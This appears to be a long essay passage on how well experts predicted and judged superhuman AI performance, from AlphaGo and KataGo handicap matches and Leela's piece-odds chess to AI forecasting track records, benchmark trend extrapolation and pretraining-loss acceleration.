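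Lee Sedol studied AlphaGo's October games and concluded that it was slightly weaker than he was. Two weeks before the match, he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 because the program had not had enough time to improve, but he said the result would be really hard to guess in a year or two (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*).

Most of the other experts also favoured Lee Sedol. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, said he would bet on the human and compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy without much experience. He pointed out that Deep Blue had started beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat Kasparov. Schaeffer thought AlphaGo might need only a year or two.

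In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, Kierulf (2016), a strong amateur and the author of Go software, assessed AlphaGo's chances more carefully than most. In the October games against Fan Hui, AlphaGo seemed very good at looking ahead, but it sometimes copied standard patterns that didn't suit the position, and it didn't seem to understand the far-reaching effects of its moves. Fan had also won two unofficial games. Kierulf was confident that this version was weaker than Lee, but he thought DeepMind could improve it in five months with more training positions, more computing power and better use of both. DeepMind had also chosen the opponent and the date itself, which suggested confidence. He expected a much stronger program in March but still thought Lee would lose a game or two and win the match.

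AlphaGo won 4–1. The encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that Lee won only the fourth game and that all five ended in resignation, so there were no final scores to show how close the games were. According to Reuters' *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016), Lee admitted that he had underestimated the program. His forecast that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 fits a player with about a 90 percent chance of winning each game. Such a player would win one game or none in about 1 of every 2,200 five-game matches.

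### Why the October games misled people

Lee was probably right about the October version of the program, which was the one he had studied. Ratings that DeepMind published in 2017 put the March version about 600 Elo points higher, enough to score 97 percent against the October version. Lee knew the program was improving, but he judged how fast by what he knew of human players, and nobody at his level improves by 600 points in five months.

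The October games would have been poor evidence of the program's strength even if DeepMind had stopped work on it, because a clean sweep shows little about how much stronger the winner is. A player about 380 Elo points stronger than Fan would win all five games more often than not, and so would one 800 points stronger.

The moves themselves can't fully make up for this. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin of victory, so once ahead it would give up a few points for safety. Manning noticed that it played very calmly and rarely started a fight. A professional could easily read this as a lack of ambition, because a human who keeps giving up points usually hasn't seen how to keep them. AlphaGo rarely needed to show more of its strength to beat Fan.

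People who used information from outside the games judged AlphaGo's strength more accurately. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, at first assumed that the challengers had no idea how strong Lee Sedol was. After hearing more about AlphaGo, she decided she had been wrong and gave each side a 50 percent chance. Lee Sedol became less confident too. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reports that on the eve of the match, after someone explained the algorithm to him, he said a clean sweep was now unlikely and that he needed to be more nervous. He still expected to win because he thought it was hard for AI to match human intuition.

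These corrections were in the right direction but too small. An outsider who knew nothing about Go and only asked why a company would arrange a public match against a champion might have given AlphaGo better odds than most professionals did. But this is only one match, and companies also arrange events that embarrass them. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's designers, said he hadn't bet on the match.

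### God on three stones

Long before AlphaGo, Go players had a saying about how far the best of them were from perfection. According to the forum member hyperpape, a top professional once said something like "I can play God on three stones." Another member thought the speaker was Otake Hideo, a leading Japanese player of the 1970s, but wrote only that he "allegedly" said it. Neither gives a date or original source, so it's best to treat the saying as an anecdote.

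The guess is still interesting because it concerns the distance to perfect play, which Elo ratings don't measure. It also has a plausible basis, since professionals review their games and find moves that lost them a point or two. A three-stone handicap is worth roughly 30 points, and each side makes 100 to 150 moves in a full game. A player who needed three stones to play God evenly would therefore lose an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points per move compared with perfect play. A professional who has spent a lifetime looking for their own errors might have some sense of whether that is about right, although they would miss any errors that no human could recognise.

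A strong program can refute the saying but can't prove it. If a program could give the best professionals four stones and win half the games, a perfect player could give them at least as many, and the professional would have been too optimistic. If the program can give only two stones, a perfect player might still be able to give three or even six.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Go professionals became much less confident after 2016. In January 2019 Shin Jin-seo, then 18 and one of the best players in South Korea, lost to the Korean program HanDol. Aju News quoted him as saying that it would be "a little difficult" for his generation to beat AI, however hard they worked.

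By 2026 Shin was the top-ranked player in the world, and he agreed to play three games in July against KataGo, the open-source program that Korean professionals use most in training. The organisers offered him a handicap, and he chose two stones. In an interview that the Korean news site Insight reported before the match, he said he thought an even game was impossible to win, but that he would probably be the favourite with three stones and that two seemed worth trying (이하영 (2026), *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*).

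Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. It also could not calculate while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. That game lasted about 290 moves, so KataGo could calculate for at most about 50 minutes. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), an online course about the series, explains that the stones and the extra time were meant to give both players roughly equal chances.

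观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the Korean agency Yonhap as saying that the Go world generally didn't expect Shin to win the series against KataGo, even with a two-stone handicap, and would have counted one win as a success. It also cites a Korean newspaper as saying that KataGo had an overwhelming record in earlier games when giving professionals two stones.

| Game | Date | Result |
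|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이복진, 2026) in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. He had aimed to win all three games, but after this defeat he thought winning even one would be hard. In the second game, he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided fights and protected his territory until he could attack safely.

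### Whether experts had overestimated the gap

In 2016 experts had thought the program was weaker than it was. The result of 2026 suggests that they may have moved too far in the other direction, but three games can't show this convincingly. Suppose the pessimists were right and Shin had a one-in-three chance in each game. He would still have won at least two of the three with probability

3 × (1/3)<sup>2</sup> × (2/3) + (1/3)<sup>3</sup> = 7/27,

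or about 26 percent. If the two sides were exactly equal, the chance would have been 50 percent. The result should therefore move people a little towards thinking the handicap was fair.

The margins are more informative than the wins. Shin's two stones were worth a lead of 18.5 points at the start of the third game, according to 观察者网. He won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about 7 points on him over some 110 moves each. In the second game it gained about 14. Shin therefore lost an average of between 0.06 and 0.1 points per move to KataGo. He may have given up some of those points on purpose, as AlphaGo did against Fan, so the figures could overstate how much better KataGo was in these two games. However, they leave out the first game, in which KataGo erased his whole lead.

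According to the same report, Shin had a 99 percent chance of winning at the start of the third game. Programs calculate such figures on the assumption that both sides will play about equally well from then on. Against a much stronger opponent, the same 18.5 points seemed to give him roughly an even chance.

The conditions also make the gap look smaller than it could be. KataGo would have been stronger with more time per move. It has little training in exploiting human weaknesses, whereas a program designed to give handicaps could look for positions that people find confusing. Shin's success is compatible with the earlier record against other professionals, because he is better than most of them.

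Shin's estimate that three stones would favour him and two were worth trying fits the evidence best. The evidence is also consistent with the old saying. If a perfect player could give Shin three stones, it would be only about one stone better than KataGo under these conditions. However, Shin grew up studying with programs, unlike professionals of Otake's generation. If they would have needed three stones against KataGo itself, the saying was too optimistic when it was first said.

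### Starting without a knight

Chess also has a handicap, called piece odds, in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces. Players usually value a knight at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. An extra knight is normally decisive between two masters.

Most engines are bad at giving odds. They calculate as if the opponent will reply as well as they would, so when they are a knight down they rate every move as nearly hopeless and have little basis for preferring a tricky one. The developers of Leela, an open-source engine, added a feature that allows for a weaker opponent. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) credits this feature with making possible a knight-odds match against Navara, a Czech grandmaster, in March 2024. The developers later trained versions of the engine specifically for odds games.

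The Leela Chess Zero project reported its own results against the grandmasters Aleksandr Lenderman (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) and Awonder Liang (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). It then went further, playing games without a rook, which are covered in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). In blitz games, Leela gave up its queen while the human gave up only a knight (Leela Chess Zero, 2026).

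| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time for each side | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Liang | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 6, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Knight | Liang | Longer | 0, 3, 1 | 38% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
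| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Queen for knight | Mostly international masters | About 3 minutes | Over 300 games | Over 86% |

Few experts had expected this. Leela Chess Zero's blog recalls that for decades people thought it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat a superhuman AI in a slow game. The players in Jerusalem, who were on average just below master level, scored only 29 percent. The developers had also expected less. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, which introduced the rook-odds version in February 2024, estimated that it would play rapid chess, which allows more time than blitz, at the level of a human rated between 2,300 and 2,500. After an upgrade a year later, its blitz results against top grandmasters corresponded to a rating of 2,909. The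 two figures aren't directly comparable, because people play worse with less time, but the upgraded version was clearly very strong.

The old belief about the rook came from games between humans. Masters knew what an extra rook was worth against someone who played about as well as they did, but they had never defended that advantage against an opponent who set problems at every move and hardly ever made a mistake. They misjudged the opponent, much as Lee misjudged the March match after judging the October games correctly.

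An engine's advantage over people, measured in pieces, depends so much on how long the people have to think that any estimate of it has to state the time limit. Liang won none of his ten fastest games but was unbeaten in the four slower ones. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was about 600 points lower in slow games than in blitz. Leela usually needed only a second or two per move in the queen-for-knight games, so extra time helped its opponents far more than it would have helped Leela.

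### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

Ratings imply that if one player reliably beats a second, and the second reliably beats a third, the first will beat the third even more reliably. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an exception, a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It won most of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat it.

In the best-known attack, the attacker lets the program build a loop of stones around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. A human can see the danger, but the program doesn't respond until the loop can't be saved, and it then loses a large part of the board at once.

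*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, without a computer's help. Both programs were examining 100,000 positions per move, a setting at which even top professionals normally can't beat them. The same researcher won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server. He also beat that bot after giving it a nine-stone handicap. By the usual handicap scale, he would be nine stones stronger than a program that was itself stronger than any professional.

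KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether this worked. Researchers retrained their attacking program against a version of KataGo from December 2023, and it won 65 percent of the games. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but the researchers found another loop attack that beat the May version. The extra training seems to have made attacks more complicated and perhaps narrowed their range, but it hasn't removed the weakness. The shapes inside the loops varied between attacks, and a human could easily handle all of them correctly.

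Professionals had studied thousands of KataGo's games, but nobody had predicted this weakness from them. Normal opponents almost never create such loops, so the games contained no sign of the problem. Only a computer search found a position that exposed it, which people could then understand in minutes. Experts were right that the program was better than they were at ordinary Go, but many would have concluded that no human could beat it with any strategy.

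This supports Kelly's argument that intelligence has no single scale, since even within Go, one part of ability did not improve with the rest. It gives less reason to expect a similar weakness in a much more capable system, because the attackers had unrestricted access to KataGo, could play it as often as they liked, and were searching for weaknesses in a system that could not learn from its defeats in the meantime.

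### Which judgments held up

Experts judged rank well once they had game results. By 2019 Shin knew that programs were better than he was, and nobody seriously disputes it now for ordinary even games. Before March 2016, AlphaGo had not played anyone at Lee's level, and most experts wrongly ranked Lee above it. They also had to judge a program that was changing faster than any human player does.

In even games, experts who correctly judged which player was stronger also predicted the winner, since the prediction required little more than that judgment. They did worse with handicaps, where they also had to judge how much stronger one player was. Chess players greatly underestimated how well an engine could play without a rook, while Go players may have slightly overestimated how well KataGo could play against a two-stone handicap.

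Shin's estimate of the distance is the best in the record. Unlike Lee, he had been able to practise against stronger programs for years and see their assessment of every move. By Kahneman and Klein's account, this gave him valid cues and a chance to learn them. His success suggests that people can develop a reliable sense of a level above their own, but only when they can practise against opponents at that level. The saying about God would be an exception if it were accurate, but nobody can check whether it is.

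Experts were worst at predicting how a stronger player would play. Kierulf thought AlphaGo did not understand the whole board. Shin knew KataGo as well as any player could, but an early move in their first game surprised him and he did not recover in that game (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He won the next two games by choosing positions where KataGo's choice of moves mattered less.

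Even the successes may not carry over to judging a superintelligence. Go has fixed rules, so even the strongest possible player can only place a stone on one of 361 points. Each game ends with a score that both sides accept, so Shin learned within hours whether he was right. The game is also finite, so perfect play exists and there is a limit to how far anyone can be from it. A system doing open-ended research could build a new instrument or switch to a different question, and scientists might need decades to agree on how much its results were worth.

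## How forecasts of unprecedented AI results turned out

Go professionals judged machines at a game they had played all their lives, and they soon found out whether they were right. AI forecasters have had to predict when machines would do things no machine had done, such as solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Many gave dates and probabilities, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasters.

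*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) made the broadest comparison, covering the 18 months up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress, with superforecasters and the general public furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

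### How Todd scored the forecasts

Many of the forecasts come from the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, and its organisers put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. For questions about quantities, each person usually gives three figures. The true value should be equally likely to fall above or below the middle figure, and should fall between the outer two half the time.

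Todd joined the panel in August 2025. He scores forecasts informally, by comparing a group's middle forecast with what happened. For his own forecasts, he also checks whether the result fell inside his range.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts: 75%; public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
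| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

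Three of Todd's results fell inside his range and two fell outside. If his ranges were the panel's outer two figures, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect about that many hits. But his forecasts for the two misses were far too low.

FrontierMath is a set of problems of the kind that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. AI could solve 19 percent of them when the panel first considered the question, and only 23 percent of the experts expected it to reach 90 percent by the end of 2030. Todd forecast 32 percent for 2026, which was bolder than most forecasts, but AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025.

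He gives two reasons for the miss. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He had also thought of a rise from 2 to 4 percent on such a test as similar to a rise from 10 to 12, when steady progress would turn 10 percent into 20.

Odds make this easier to see. A score of 19 percent means odds of 0.19/0.81, or 0.23 solved problems for each unsolved one. Todd's 32 percent means odds of 0.47, about twice as high. The actual 94 percent means odds of 15.7, about 67 times the odds at 19 percent. Someone who expects the percentage to rise slowly doesn't see how quickly it can cross the middle of the scale.

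Bolder revenue forecasts weren't clearly more accurate. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion was too low, but Todd's middle forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies now looks too high. If the total ends the year at $150 billion, his forecast will have been 50 percent too high and theirs 40 percent too low. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast timeline, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

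The worst misses concerned open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

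### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies did well in Todd's comparison, but some of their best-known predictions failed. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025 and a prediction by OpenAI head Sam Altman about AI agents joining the workforce that year. Only one of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026 came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

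The site's editors choose the loudest predictions, which are more likely to be wrong. They also grade each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true. Todd measures how late each prediction was, and the same people look much better by that measure. Company leaders also see models before anyone else and decide how much to spend on the next one, so their accuracy may come more from inside information than from good intuition about unfamiliar capabilities.

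Experts' and leaders' forecasts can be hard to compare because they concern different things. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, including AI that develops new cancer cures by itself. But the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description. An expert who is sure that exactly 23 percent of the others will choose it would also answer 23, despite being certain that it won't be the majority view.

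### A tournament from 2022

Todd picked his own examples, so an earlier tournament that fixed its questions in advance is a useful comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how, from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI progress, climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

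Four of the answers concerned what AI had achieved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
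| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were closely connected, because language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all four scores together. The groups therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

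The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Raising every forecast of progress because the AI forecasts had been too low would have made these forecasts even less accurate.

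Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Superforecasters earned their reputations on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is often right, and this habit may have hurt them on AI.

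### Beliefs about what no method could do

Expert intuition also includes beliefs about what is impossible, which usually come without a date or a probability. Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem has no fast solution, so they assume this about a few well-studied problems and work out which others would then be hard too. In October 2026, results from AI overturned two of these assumptions and a widespread belief about multiplication.

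- **3SUM** is the problem of finding out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Known methods took about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for a list of *n* numbers, and researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent.
- **All-pairs shortest paths** is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, such as the towns on a road map. Researchers assumed that the exponent could not be lower than 3.
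- **Integer multiplication** takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps with the method taught at school, where *n* is the number of digits in each number. Mathematicians had reduced this to about *n* log *n* steps, and most experts believed that nobody could do better.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, simplifies and strengthens a proof that an unreleased Anthropic model had produced, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The same month, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies integers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

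These beliefs rested mainly on decades of failed attempts to find something faster. That record is a reference class made up entirely of searches by people, so it is good evidence that people would struggle to find a faster method, but weaker evidence that none exists. AI later found a faster method that those searches had missed.

The experts were only slightly wrong about the quantities, though. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by a factor of

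1,000,000<sup>0.0008</sup> ≈ 1.011,

or about 1 percent, ignoring fixed costs that could easily outweigh the saving. A programmer who had relied on the old belief would have lost almost nothing. There is also a risk of remembering only the beliefs that fell. AI proved other conjectures that autumn, including the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and most mathematicians had long believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

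### Trend lines against intuition

Extending a trend beat individual judgment in the 2022 tournament, and it would have helped Todd in 2025 if he had chosen the faster trend instead of a compromise. It also worked for predicting how well AI would forecast. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Several systems matched superforecasters in July 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had been doubtful, based on his impression of language models.

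Most tests stop being useful for measuring a trend once AI gets nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works somewhat like an Elo rating. A statistical model uses the scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so two AI models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. As with Elo, the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between ratings matter.

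Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. Adding 14 points gives a projection of 168 for November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The projection was about five months behind, which is a small error because the uncertainty in a single score covers half a year's progress. People who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve an open problem were wrong by much more.

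Someone who extrapolated the trend in early 2024 would have done worse. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April of that year. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, fit best on three of four measures. The reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Nobody could have predicted this from the earlier scores, because the method that caused it wasn't yet in use.

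The length of the software tasks that AI can complete also broke from its earlier trend. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, it grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026, which shortened the doubling time from about seven and a half months to three and a half. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, but here even a forecast that correctly extrapolated the old rate would have been too low.

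### When pretraining loss began falling faster

The sharpest break appeared in November 2026, in a measure that researchers had considered unusually steady. A language model begins its training by learning to predict text. Its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>) / *N*.

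Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor would give every piece a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero.

OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the probability given to the right piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year on average before the change and about 17 percent a year after it. Over the nine months to November, extending the old trend gives a fall of 0.017, while the new trend gives 0.117.

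Extrapolation therefore failed too, and in the same direction as intuition. But there are reasons not to conclude that AI suddenly began improving seven times as fast. The break is recent and based on few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. It adds that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index has a matching break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

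The cause may also be fairly ordinary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the trend was slow before 2026 because one company was having difficulties, and it sped up as that company caught up. Outsiders who extended the slow trend couldn't have known this from the numbers.

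The cause of the recent speed-up on the index is also unclear. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explains most of the speed-up. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's scores began rising twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit later. Both explanations fit the past equally well, but only METR's gives a reason to expect further acceleration.

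### What a score leaves unsaid

Loss and the index can diverge because they measure different things. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss reflects how well a raw model compresses text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed a gain equal to about a year and a half of progress at the index's recent pace.

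A model that scores 174 on the index instead of 169 does better on a collection of tests, but the score doesn't show which new tasks it can do. Nobody can tell from the five-point difference whether the model could find a drug target that the other would miss. The score is quite good for judging which system is stronger and gives a rough idea of how much stronger, but it shows almost nothing about what the system would achieve or how.

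How far a capability seems to lie beyond existing ones depends on the unit of measurement, and even an intuitive unit such as task length can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

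All such measures depend on tests that some systems fail. If a model passed every test, its score would show only the minimum level of its ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring these capabilities is already becoming more difficult. Forecasters can extend a trend line past the last test on a graph, but they have no results there to compare it with.

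### How far the record can be trusted

Todd scored a period of fast progress, and in such a period anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look skilled. Having many questions doesn't fix this if the answers move together. When *n* results have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. Twenty benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2 questions. The last few years may therefore amount to little more than one test of whether AI would move quickly, and a stopped clock could have passed it.

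The boldest forecast, *AI 2027*, however, predicted faster progress than was measured. Two of its contributors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. Some people with no special reputation got the timing right. In a small play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, traders considered 2026 the most likely year, at 41 percent, while 2025 was still possible and had a 16 percent chance. But there are hundreds of such markets, so some will be right by luck.

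Forecasters were also about right on AI's economic effects. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he finds none. The same people were far too cautious about AI's benchmark results, so their errors on benchmarks don't necessarily carry over to other forecasts.

A more basic limitation is that most of the questions concerned a level people had already described. FrontierMath has a maximum score of 100 percent, and human mathematicians wrote its problems and knew the answers. Forecasters had to guess when AI would reach that level, without having to imagine what lies beyond it. The Millennium problem comes closer to testing that, because nobody knew the solution, but people had still stated the problem and could say in advance what would count as solving it. None of the questions concerned achievements that nobody had thought of, and it is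 hard to see how anyone could have written one that did.

### Patel and Erdil

The events of 2026 changed some people's minds much more than others'. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

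Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would improve itself rapidly and become better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The two men are forecasting different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable, but Erdil clearly expects a longer wait. Even so, 20 percent is a substantial chance for such a drastic change within about two years.

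Better forecasts of benchmark scores wouldn't necessarily make people agree on when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected it before 2030 usually made bolder benchmark forecasts too. But people can also expect it later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is, and this is an important part of Erdil's disagreement with Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters. Someone who had predicted the 94 percent score on FrontierMath exactly could still consistently forecast human-level AI for 2040.

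Patel reasons from mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, to research and then to every field. The inference is only as strong as the similarity between them. Erdil's caution depends on the tests missing important abilities, which is plausible but becomes less so each time AI does something that people had cited as an example of such an ability, as Todd cited new ideas in mathematics.

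Their track records don't show who is right either. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were no more likely than the least accurate quarter to hold a particular view of the far future.

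## Whether people can judge work they could not have done

Forecasters tried to judge AI results before those results existed. Once a system has produced something, people can examine it, and they may recognise good work they could never have done themselves, as the grandmasters did with Kasparov's idea. If this holds generally, people can wait to see what a far more capable system does and don't need to imagine it beforehand.

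### Finding factors and multiplying them

Someone with a pencil could find two numbers that multiply to 8,633 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, succeeding at the 24th, 89. Checking a friend's claim that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A person could multiply two 100-digit primes by hand in about 10,000 small steps, but recovering them from the product by trial division would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better methods exist, but they still take vastly longer than the check.

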